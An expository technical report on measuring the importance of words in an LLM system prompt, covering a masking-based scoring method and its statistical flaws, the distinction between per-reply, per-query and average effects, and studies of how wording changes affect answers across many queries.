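# Does the Importance of a Word in a System Prompt Depend on the User's Query?

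## Background: system prompts and word importance scores

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build a product on such a model, such as a coding assistant, usually put standing instructions before the user's message. These instructions are called the system prompt, and the user's message is called the user query. A very short system prompt might be "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python." The model receives the system prompt and the query as one stretch of text and generates a reply.

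OpenAI (2024) distinguishes system prompts from user queries by origin. "Developer" messages, formerly "system" messages, come from whoever built the application, and "user" messages come mainly from the people who use it. A developer writes a system prompt once, and it then precedes many different queries. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), instructions that serve many requests cannot be as specific as a single request, and their author does not know what the requests will be.

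A model can give different replies to the same input. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then samples one, as an explainer from the University of New Mexico describes. Anthropic's glossary defines temperature as the setting that controls how random this choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, while at a higher temperature it picks less likely tokens more often. A run is one generation from a fixed prompt and query. Two runs with the same prompt, query and settings may produce replies of 60 and 75 words.

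Developers used to lower the temperature when they wanted more consistent output, but they can't do this on many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the models that return an error for any temperature other than the default, and an error message posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction on a small GPT-5 model. Anyone measuring such a model has to accept the randomness and repeat the runs.

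### Why developers want to know which words matter

A single instruction in a system prompt can do harm that its author does not foresee. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. While preparing to release a new model, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The instruction limited text between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Users were complaining of a drop in quality, to which two unrelated changes had also contributed. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length limit for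 two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

So the same line had looked harmless on one set of tasks and harmful on another. This doesn't prove that its effect depends on the task, since a 3% difference may be partly due to chance, but it gives a developer reason to ask whether it does.

The opposite worry is that most of a prompt does nothing. By July 2026 Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old text had suited most requests but was wrong for others. One rule was to write no code comments by default, which didn't work for a user who wanted documentation or for complicated code that needed a long explanation. Anthropic had kept the rule anyway because older models commented badly without it.

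Removing a line and rerunning the evaluations is a coarse way to find out what a prompt does. Word importance scoring applies the same idea to single words.

### The masking method

This report's question stems from a method that four researchers at the company DataRobot published in March 2024. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Explanations that look inside a model usually rely on attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each token draws on the others as the model computes. Providers of closed models often do not release these weights. A word may also receive a lot of attention without affecting the reply's length, readability or bias, which developers tend to care about.

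Their method needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It starts with the unaltered system prompt and a user query, from which the model generates several outputs. These form the baseline. The method then masks one word of the system prompt by putting an underscore in its place, so that the Python prompt above becomes "_ concisely and always suggest using Python", and the model generates several outputs again. A scoring function turns each output into a number. This can be any rule that does so, such as a word count or a check for whether the reply mentions Python. The average distance between the masked scores and the baseline scores is the importance of the masked word. Then the next word takes its turn, until every word has a score. As a formula:

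$$w(k) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,f(m(s_k,u_j)) - f(m(s,u_j))\,\bigr|$$

The symbols are:

- $s$ is the original system prompt, and $s_k$ is the same prompt with word $k$ masked.
- $u_j$ is the $j$-th user query, out of $M$ queries in all.
- $m(s,u_j)$ is an output that the model generates from prompt $s$ and query $u_j$.
- $f$ is the scoring function.
- $N$ is the number of runs for each pairing of a prompt with a query, and $i$ counts them.
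- $w(k)$ is the word importance score of word $k$.

The index $i$ appears under the summation sign but not inside the bars, so the formula as written adds the same term $N$ times. The paper's step-by-step description makes it fairly clear that each $i$ is meant to stand for a new run. It leaves unclear whether each masked output should be compared with the baseline output of the same number or with the average of the baseline outputs.

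An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works and why the method of comparing replies can matter. It uses one query, three runs and word count as the scoring function. The baseline replies have 60, 75 and 66 words. With "concisely" masked, they have 140, 120 and 151. Pairing the replies in order gives absolute differences of 80, 45 and 85, so "concisely" scores 70. Comparing each masked reply with the baseline average of 67 words also gives 70. With "Answer" masked instead, the replies have 70, 62 and 71 words. Pairing them in order gives a score of 9.3, while comparing them with the baseline average gives 4. Neither score reflects much of an effect, since the average lengths with and without "Answer" masked differ by less than one word. Chance variation alone can produce scores above zero because absolute differences don't cancel out.

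Taking absolute values also removes direction from the score. A word that lengthens a reply gets the same score as one that shortens it by the same number of words. Hackmann and colleagues list a directional version among possible extensions.

They took the idea from permutation importance, a technique for models that predict from tables of data, which they credit to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. To find out how much a model relies on one column, such as a customer's age, the analyst shuffles the values in that column and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they barely get worse, the model relies little on age. In the masking method, the words of the system prompt take the place of the columns.

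The analogy with permutation importance is loose in two ways. First, permutation importance measures a loss of accuracy against known right answers, whereas a word count has no right answer, and masking can show only that something changed. Second, permutation importance averages a column's importance over the many rows of a table. The nearest thing to a row here is a user query, so the analogy holds only if the test includes a fair number of queries.

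Each generation costs money, though. A prompt of seven words needs eight versions, the original and one for each masked word. At three runs each, that is 24 generations for one query and 1,200 for fifty. The DataRobot team masked even words like "and" to show that the method works on them, but would leave them out in practice to save money. For long prompts, they suggest masking whole sections first, then masking paragraphs, sentences and words only in the sections that turn out to matter.

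### The experiments of 2024

Such a method is hard to test because nobody knows the true importance of a word. Hackmann and colleagues addressed this by adding a suffix, a short instruction with a predictable effect, to the end of each system prompt. If "Give a detailed answer" makes replies much longer, at least one of its four words should receive a high importance score for word count.

They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama2-13B, at temperature 1 with three runs per prompt. Both are long out of date; OpenAI had scheduled that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down in September 2024. They scored every output on word count, Flesch reading-ease and topic similarity. Flesch reading-ease is a standard readability formula in which a higher number means easier text. Topic similarity measures how close a reply is in meaning to a topic such as "AI". A second, smaller model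 converts the reply and the topic name into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The researchers used both artificial and human-written queries. For the artificial set, they collected 112 topics and had GPT-4 write three personas and three questions for each. They used the personas as system prompts ("You are a surgeon", "You answer like Al Gore") and paired each with a question on a related topic. The human-written questions came from the test set SQuAD 2, and some of them have no answer. The researchers could not match personas to these questions, so they used one fixed system prompt, "Answer truthfully.", and a different group of suffixes.

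| Queries | Suffix | Scoring function | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | "Give a detailed answer" | Word count | Longer replies |
| Artificial | "Prefer technical terms" | Flesch reading-ease | Harder text |
| Artificial | "Focus on how … could help", with a company's name filled in | Topic similarity to the company | More about the company |
| SQuAD 2 | "Respond in the form of a long story" | Word count | Longer replies |
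| SQuAD 2 | "Explain the answer like I am five" | Flesch reading-ease | Easier text |
| SQuAD 2 | "Describe if there are any relationships to AI research" | Topic similarity to AI | More about AI |

For each case, the researchers compared the impact of the whole suffix on the score with the highest importance score of any word in the suffix. The two correlated positively for every combination of model, query set, suffix and scoring function. They had too few results for Llama2-13B to be certain that the method works as well on that model, but none of those results conflicted with the trend.

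The highest-scoring word in a suffix usually scored higher than the impact of the whole suffix. The researchers had expected this, since one word may raise a score while another lowers it, leaving the suffix with nearly no overall effect. Chance also makes this result more likely, because the largest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

"Respond in the form of a long story" was the exception. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on the SQuAD 2 questions, the suffix usually lengthened replies by more than the score of any single word in it. The researchers suggest that "long" and "story" both add length, and that the model needs the full suffix for the effect to appear. The first suggestion fits the result well, since "story" can still add length when "long" is masked. The second fits less well. If the effect required every word, masking any one of them would have removed it, and that word would have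 scored as high as the whole suffix. Overlap between the two words seems the better explanation, and masking one word at a time will tend to underrate words whose effects overlap.

The positive correlation is decent evidence that the method gives higher scores to stronger instructions, but it may also come partly from how the comparison was made. Both quantities depend on outputs from the prompt with its suffix in place. If the same three outputs were used for both, an unusually long reply among them would tend to raise both numbers. This might partly explain why the correlation was positive even for pairs in which the suffix was not aimed at the score, although real side effects would also produce this pattern (a more detailed answer may well be harder to read). A correlation between suffixes and their top words also does not show whether the method ranks the words within a suffix correctly,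 or whether a word would keep its score under another query.

### Where the query comes in

Suppose we measure the importance of the word "Python" in the prompt from the beginning, using a scoring function that gives 1 if the reply mentions Python and 0 if it does not. When a user asks how to rename five hundred files, the reply suggests a Python script if the word is present but might offer a shell command if it is masked, so the importance score of "Python" is close to 1. When another user asks why a Python script crashes, the reply mentions Python either way, so the score is close to 0. These examples are invented but realistic, and they make it doubtful that "Python" has a single importance score in this prompt.

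Hackmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion of limitations. They write that a model's attention to a word in the suffix will change with the user's input, and they conclude that there is "variability of importance scores across runs". They propose attention as the cause, citing the 2017 paper that introduced the attention-based architecture of these models, but report no measurement of it.

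The word "runs" is ambiguous here. If it means repetitions of the whole procedure with new queries, the query may well explain part of the variation, though chance will have contributed too. If it means repetitions with the same query, the query cannot explain the variation. At temperature 1 and with three outputs per prompt, scores would vary between repetitions even for a model that treated every query alike.

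The experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities. The paper's abstract describes scores "aggregated over multiple user inputs", and the formula allows any number $M$ of them, but Hackmann and colleagues' table of settings lists only one user input per prompt. With $M = 1$, the sum over queries has a single term, so the result is a word's score under one query and cannot show how that score would vary across others.

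Comparing one prompt with another does not help either. In the sample of artificial data printed in the paper, the Al Gore persona gets a question about plant-based diets, the Greta Thunberg persona gets one about plastic waste, and the Jane Goodall persona gets one about endangered species. If "detailed" scored higher under Al Gore than under Jane Goodall, the reason might be the persona, the question or chance.

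The SQuAD 2 half of the study came closer. There the system prompt stayed the same while the questions changed, so the data might have given a first answer about whether the importance of a word such as "story" depends on the query. However, the researchers used the data only for the correlation between suffixes and top words. They did not report how any one word's score varied between questions, or whether it varied more than expected from three runs at temperature 1. A larger $M$ would not have been enough by itself either, because the formula averages over the queries. A word that matters a lot for one query in ten can have the same average as a word that matters a little for all of them.

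Other work also removes part of the input and observes how the output changes. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) study how a closed model's outputs depend on each input token, with audits in law and medicine in mind. Some newer methods explicitly define their scores for a single case. For example, the score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the probability of a given response changes when the information from one prompt token is removed.

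*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) works with one question at a time. The researchers split a prompt into three components, remove each in turn, sample five answers and count how often they differ from the baseline. In one example, two people assemble a 360-piece puzzle at a combined six pieces per minute, and the model has to give the time in hours. All five baseline answers are 1. Without the component that calls for a conversion to hours, four of the five answers are 60, the number of minutes, and the fifth is 30. The conversion matters a great deal to that puzzle, but the result doesn't show whether it would matter to any other question.

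## Choosing what to measure: one reply, one query or all users

A developer who asks whether "Python" matters in a system prompt could have several questions in mind. The concern may be a reply that a user has already received, the replies that one query tends to get, or the product as a whole. Each calls for a different quantity:

- **The effect on one reply already given** is the difference that the word made to that reply, on that occasion.
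- **The per-query effect** is the expected score with the word minus the expected score without it, for one query. An expected score is the average that the scores would approach over a very large number of runs.
- **The average effect** is the mean of the per-query effects over a stated query mix, meaning the proportions in which different kinds of query occur.

Researchers who explain models for tabular data similarly distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, such as a single patient's diagnosis, from global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour across a dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each part's influence. Few earlier works had treated the behaviour to explain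 as an explicit choice.

The average effect across all users is global, and the effects for one query and one reply are local. Work on tabular data rarely needs two local quantities, because most models there return the same prediction for the same row. A language model samples its replies, so one reply may be quite unlike the usual replies to the same query.

### A worked example

This example uses the Python prompt again and scores each reply 1 if it mentions Python and 0 if it does not. The expected score is the share of replies that mention Python. The rates below are invented.

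| Kind of query | Rate with "Python" | Rate with "Python" masked | Per-query effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to rename many files | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A request that already names Python | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ideas for a birthday present | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| A request for JavaScript only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If all four kinds of query are equally common, the average effect is (0.55 + 0.00 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.25. Now suppose the product is popular with Python programmers, so 80% of queries already name Python and the other three kinds split the remaining 20% equally. The average effect falls to about 0.07, although the model, the prompt and the numbers in the table haven't changed.

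In real evaluations too, the average effect depends on the mix of questions. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) tested a method for retrieving text to help answer questions. The method raised the success rate by 28.7 percentage points on 5,918 "bridge" questions, which require linking one fact to another, and by 4.2 points on 1,487 questions that compare two things. The overall gain was 23.8 points, mostly because bridge questions were about four times as common. With equal numbers of each kind, the average gain would have been about 16 points.

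Anyone who reports an average effect therefore has to state the query mix and whether the claim covers only the test queries or the wider population they represent. For AI benchmarks, *New Report* from NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) adds that a tester who cares only about a specific set of questions, such as a driving test whose questions are public, needs to measure only the variation between runs. Users' queries are rarely a fixed set known in advance.

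### Splitting a score into its parts

A simple formula separates the word's effect from everything else that moves a score:

$$Y_{wqr} = \mu + Q_q + W_w + (WQ)_{wq} + \varepsilon_{wqr}$$

Here $Y_{wqr}$ is the score of one reply, $w$ records whether the word is present or masked, $q$ is the query and $r$ is the run. The numbers below come from the Python example with an equal mix.

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, the average score across both versions of the prompt and all the queries. It is 0.4875.
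- $Q_q$ is the query term: how far the replies to a query score above or below the overall mean, averaged over both versions of the prompt. It is +0.1875 for file renaming and −0.3375 for birthday presents.
- $W_w$ is the word term: how far the presence or absence of the word moves the score on average. It is +0.125 with "Python" present and −0.125 with it masked, and the gap between them is the average effect of 0.25.
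- $(WQ)_{wq}$ is the word-by-query term: how far a particular pairing departs from what the other terms predict. For file renaming it is +0.15 with the word and −0.15 without it.
- $\varepsilon_{wqr}$ is run noise, the gap between one reply's score and the expected score for that prompt and query. A file-renaming reply that mentions Python has a noise term of +0.05, and the one in twenty that doesn't has −0.95.

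For file renaming with the word present, the first four terms add up to 0.4875 + 0.1875 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.95, the rate in the table. Subtracting the expected score without the word from the expected score with it cancels the overall mean and the query term:

$$\text{per-query effect} = (W_1 - W_0) + \bigl((WQ)_{1q} - (WQ)_{0q}\bigr)$$

The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for present and masked. For file renaming this gives 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55.

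The effect of a word in the system prompt depends on the query only if the word-by-query term differs from zero. A large query term isn't enough, because it shows only that replies differ between queries. For example, replies about birthday presents mention Python far less often than replies to users who name it, whether or not the word's effect varies.

The word term and the word-by-query term also change with the mix of queries. When 80% of queries already name Python, the average effect is 0.07, and the effect for the file-renaming query is 0.48 above average instead of 0.30. The per-query effects stay the same, so they are worth reporting alongside the average.

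This way of splitting a score comes from generalizability theory, which language testers use to find out how much of a mark is due to the rater or the task. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to apply it to language models that grade 120 requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one set of instructions agreed closely (a median of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once disagreement between models and between wordings counted as error. Likewise, running a single query many times can't show whether a word's importance depends on the query, so estimating all the terms takes several queries with several runs of each.

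*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a similar formula, but it treats prompt variants as a random sample of wordings that all ask for the same thing. A masked prompt may well ask for something else, which is the reason for testing it. The two versions of the prompt are therefore a fixed comparison, and only the queries are a sample.

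### The effect on a reply already given

Suppose a user asks for JavaScript only, but the reply mentions Python. The developer wants to know whether the word "Python" in the system prompt caused this, so they mask it and rerun the query many times. If 5% of the new replies mention Python, that rate still doesn't show whether the original reply would have mentioned Python if the word had been masked.

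*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap in computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms. An intervention means changing a system and observing new outcomes, while a counterfactual is how a past outcome would have differed under the change if the same random influences had been at work.

The rates only narrow the answer to a range. Out of every 100 JavaScript requests, 20 get a reply that mentions Python when the word is present and 5 when it is masked. If those 5 requests are all among the 20, the word made the difference in 15 of the 20 cases, or 75%. If none of them are, it made the difference in all 20. More reruns can't show which is true, because both possibilities produce the same rates.

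A definite answer requires an assumption about how chance affects the model's choices. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that a random number is added to the model's score for each possible token and that the token with the highest total is chosen. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. They work out which random numbers are consistent with the reply and reuse them after the change.

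*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) builds on the same assumption. A different token can replace one in the original reply only if the original token has become less likely relative to the new one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cautions that such methods always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred. The assumption about chance therefore tends to keep the reconstructed reply closer to the original than a rerun would be.

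Other researchers avoid reconstructing a reply and work with the probability of the one that the user received. *ContextCite* (2024) obtains this by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares two such probabilities:

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt with one token unknown})}$$

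The method averages over every token that could have stood in the token's place, giving more weight to likelier ones, instead of deleting the token. If a short reply has probability 0.008 with the full prompt and 0.002 with the token unknown, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a common check on such scores, which is that removing the highest-ranked parts should lower the reply's probability the most.

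These scores depend on the exact wording of the reply, so a word could score highly because it changed the phrasing, even if it had little effect on whether the reply mentioned Python. They also require token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model running on one's own machine but which vendors often don't provide.

### What an average can conceal

If a word raises the score by 0.2 for half of all queries and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the signed mean of its effects is 0 and the mean absolute effect is 0.2. The signed mean shows how much removing the word would change the overall rate, while the mean absolute effect shows the typical size of the change for a single query. In the Python example, both are 0.25 because none of the effects is negative.

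The comparison questions in *More Context, Same Budget* show partial cancellation. The retrieval method improved 163 answers and harmed 101, so the signed average was 0.04 even though nearly 18% of the answers changed. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

To calculate a mean absolute effect, the tester has to average the runs for each query before taking the absolute value. Hackmann and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value first, so random variation between runs adds to the score. For the JavaScript requests, the per-query effect is 0.15, but a random reply with the word would differ from a random reply without it 23% of the time.

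Even an absolute average combines the size of an effect with how common it is. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicts the risk of death from the records of 14,407 people. They plotted one dot per person instead of one bar per measurement, and found that some measurements with low overall importance strongly affected the predictions for a few people.

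The usual summary of how one input affects a tabular model is a partial dependence plot, a single curve of the model's average prediction as that input varies. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed that this curve can be badly misleading. They simulated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one input when a second input was zero or more, and fell by 5 when the second input was negative. Both situations were equally common, so the average curve was nearly flat and the first input seemed irrelevant. The established remedy is an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each data point and here makes the opposite slopes obvious. Parallel lines would mean that the input has the same effect in every case.

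For a masked word, each query's line needs only two points, its average score with the word masked and with the word present. The per-query effect is the rise from the first to the second. The average score for file renaming rises from 0.40 to 0.95, while the average for requests that name Python stays at 1.00. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest starting all the lines at the same height, which removes the query term and makes the lines easier to compare.

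*VINE* (2019) points out that in such plots, the lines cover one another when there are many cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends the plots as a supplement to average curves, but notes that they don't identify which other input causes the differences. Grouping the cases can help identify it. In the bike-rental example from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), separate curves for working days and days off show that the hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently in the two groups. A developer could similarly report one average per kind of query. With a language model, though, both ends of each line are estimates from a limited number of runs, so the lines won't be perfectly parallel even if the word has the same effect on every query.

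### Which target suits which task

The word's effect on a single reply is the right measure for debugging that reply, if the developer has the token probabilities and accepts the assumptions. Otherwise, the per-query effect is a practical substitute. It is often more useful anyway, because changing the prompt can only affect future replies. If replies to JavaScript requests mention Python 20% of the time with the word and 5% without it, the developer has reason to reword the instruction, whether or not the word caused the reply the user complained about.

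For pruning a prompt, the main thing to measure is the average effect of a deletion over the queries the product receives. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but a developer with a different mix of tasks could get a different result. Per-query effects matter too, because a deletion that is harmless on average may spoil the replies to a minority of queries.

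Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, presents a tool that edits a coding agent's instructions and keeps a new one only if it helps overall and makes no single task noticeably worse. To decide which existing instructions to delete, it runs the tasks with and without each one. It counts only the tasks in which the instruction entered the model's context, and never deletes an instruction that went unused in the tests. This amounts to choosing a query mix, since a rule about billing code would look useless in a test where hardly any task involved billing. A word in a system prompt is always in context, so the closest equivalent is to include enough queries on which the word could plausibly matter. The tool still makes mistakes. In one test it kept a useless instruction that the agent had never opened, because two tasks passed less often without it, probably by chance.

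To find out how a word affects a product's users, an auditor needs to average its effect over all their queries, using either a sample of real queries or a good estimate of the mix. The auditor should also report the mean absolute effect and a breakdown by kind of query, since an instruction that helps some users and harms others can have a signed average of zero. A breakdown also makes problems easier to trace. The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code affected different slices of traffic at different times, and according to Anthropic, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

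## What studies found when one instruction met many queries

In *Prompting Science Report 1* (March 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how one small change of wording affected answers to many different queries. The queries came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% of them right. The team put either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question" before each question, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer each version 100 times.

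GPT-4o's accuracy on one question was 61 percentage points higher with "Please" than with "I order", and on another it was 63 points lower. Among the ten largest differences in each direction, the smallest were 22 points in favour of "Please" and 28 points against it.

Across the whole set of questions, the two wordings performed nearly equally well. The researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 100 trials, in at least 90, and in at least 51. For GPT-4o, the wordings differed by at most 4 percentage points on these counts, and the differences could be due to chance. But with "Please", GPT-4o mini reached at least 51 correct answers on 6.6 percentage points more of the questions, a gap that chance alone would produce only about six times in a thousand. Even that gap is small compared with differences of 60 points on single questions.

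The polite and commanding words were in the user message, and the system prompt stayed the same throughout, so the study is only indirect evidence about words in a system prompt. In a more directly relevant footnote, Meincke and colleagues report that removing the whole system prompt had no noticeable effect on average performance, but that performance on individual questions "may vary". They give no figures for this.

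### Could chance alone produce such swings?

The twenty listed differences are the most extreme of 198, and the p-values beside them treat each one as if it were the only comparison. Some differences would look large even if the wording had no effect on any question. How large depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a difference between two measured rates:

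$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy on the question and $n$ is the number of trials for each wording. The standard error is largest when the model gets the question right half the time, and with 100 trials it is about 7 points. If accuracy were 50% on each of the 198 questions and the wording had no effect, the largest difference in each direction would typically be about 19 points.

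The differences of 61 and 63 points are far beyond that. Of the 20 listed differences, 17 remain significant even after the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here 198.

A later Wharton study does much worse on the same check. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (August 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the popular belief that models answer better when users threaten or bribe them. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations, including a threat to kick a puppy and the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Five models from Google and OpenAI answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from another test, MMLU-Pro. This time the researchers ran only 25 trials for each question and prompt, at temperature 1.

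In most comparisons, the variations had little or no effect on average, but performance on individual questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. The researchers concluded that wording can dramatically change performance on a single question, and that nobody can reliably predict which questions it will affect.

With 25 trials, the standard error of a change in accuracy is about 14 points when accuracy is 50%. Eight variations on 198 questions also make 1,584 comparisons for each model, many more than in March. The table shows the largest rise or fall that chance would typically produce for one model if accuracy were 50% on every question and the wording had no effect.

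| Study and test | Trials per wording | Comparisons per model | Typical largest swing from chance | Largest reported rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, GPQA | 100 | 198 | 19 points | 61 and 63 points |
| August, GPQA | 25 | 1,584 | 47 points | 36 and 28 points |
| August, MMLU-Pro | 25 | 800 | 44 points | 28 and 35 points |

So the largest swings in the August study are no bigger than chance could produce. Assuming 50% accuracy does overstate the effect of chance, because scores vary less on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. But even if only a quarter of the GPQA comparisons involved questions near 50%, the largest swing from chance would typically be about 41 points. Testing single questions for statistical significance doesn't help much either, because roughly 80 of the 1,584 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

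A list of extremes from 25 trials can't establish whether threats and tips affect every question alike, so anyone who cites those swings as proof of query dependence is claiming too much.

Some of the average effects look more reliable. A fake email that threatened to shut the model down if it made a mistake sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro, because they often responded to the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points, but no other model showed a comparable gain.

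### What 100 trials at temperature 0 are worth

The March result passes the check only if the trials were independent, meaning that the chance error in one reply was unrelated to the chance error in the next. This is doubtful because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time. In principle, all 100 replies to a prompt should then be identical, but they still vary, partly because of small differences in how the provider's servers carry out the calculation. If such a difference affects many requests at once, those replies will tend to be right or wrong together.

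In the extreme case where the 100 trials consisted of ten groups of ten identical replies, they would carry no more information than ten trials. The standard error would be 22 points, and the largest of 198 differences due to chance would typically be about 60 points, close to the reported figures. Nothing in the study suggests that the trials were this alike, so the wording probably did change the answers to at least some questions. Still, the published p-values are too small if the trials were correlated. Alternating the polite and commanding requests is an easy precaution, since a temporary change on the servers would then affect both wordings.

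Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a real effect. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 49% with one wording and 51% with the other, and a single wrong answer has the rest. Accuracy then rises by 2 points at temperature 1, but it can jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100% at temperature 0, because the second wording makes the right answer the most likely one. Developers whose models accept only the default temperature will probably see smaller swings from such wording changes.

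### One word in 1,024 versions of a question

Reading a model's probabilities directly removes sampling noise. Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, did this with models whose parameters are public. In one experiment, Muse Glimmer chose between a $200 flight that took five hours and a $350 flight that took two. Mohammadi then changed "costs $200" to "costs only $200", a common way to make a price seem low. The probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 44% to 53%, making it the model's preferred option.

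Mohammadi repeated the test on 1,024 versions of the question, made by combining ten small edits. The edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, didn't change the choice being offered. Adding "only" raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. About two thirds of the versions showed no rise, though anyone who had tested only the original version would have expected one.

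This is stronger evidence than either Wharton study that a word's effect can depend on the text around it, because the comparison has no run-to-run noise. However, the word was in the question, not the system prompt, and the 1,024 versions were all phrasings of the same question. The result also varied by model. In two of Google's Gemma models, "only" consistently had the opposite of the effect a marketer would want, lowering the probability of the cheaper flight in nearly every version.

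### Which queries respond to "think step by step"

For some instructions, researchers can predict fairly well which queries the instruction will affect. The best-studied of these instructions is "think step by step", the usual form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, chain-of-thought raised average performance by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks together, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers' own tests showed the same pattern, with hardly any gain on commonsense or reading comprehension questions.

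Performance on the three kinds of task that benefited most rose 11.4 points, from 45.5 to 56.9. The instruction would raise a product's overall average by about 1.8 points if such tasks made up 10% of its queries, and by about 10 points if they made up 90%.

Sprague and colleagues also looked for a simple marker of which questions benefit from chain-of-thought in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and professional subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. This marker has limited use for prediction, because a developer can't see the response in advance and the instruction itself may cause the model to write equations. For the non-mathematical questions, the researchers found no feature that indicated when chain-of-thought would help.

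Most of these results come from older models, but later work supports the general pattern and adds some complications. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, using the GPQA questions and 25 trials for each. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of five models without built-in reasoning by 4.4 to 13.5 points. For three of the five, however, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials fell significantly, including a drop of 17.2 points for Gemini Pro 1.5.

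This combination is good evidence that the instruction had opposite effects on different questions. The average should not have risen unless the instruction helped on some questions, and the share with perfect scores should not have fallen unless it hurt on others. This argument doesn't rely on picking out the questions with the largest swings, so it avoids the problem with the August study. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces mistakes on easy questions that the model would otherwise get right.

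*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2025 conference paper, reports in its full title that chain-of-thought can reduce performance on tasks where thinking makes humans worse. Research on human thinking may therefore help identify another group of queries on which the instruction might do harm.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, treat a problem as a chain of steps and predict mathematically how many worked examples a simple learner needs to find the right answer. If every step uses the same operation, an example with ten steps gives ten observations of that operation, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This advantage disappears if each step uses a different operation, because the observations can't be pooled. Experiments on artificial tasks agreed with the prediction. The learner in the theory only counts outcomes, so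 it is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary queries.

### When the model reasons without the instruction

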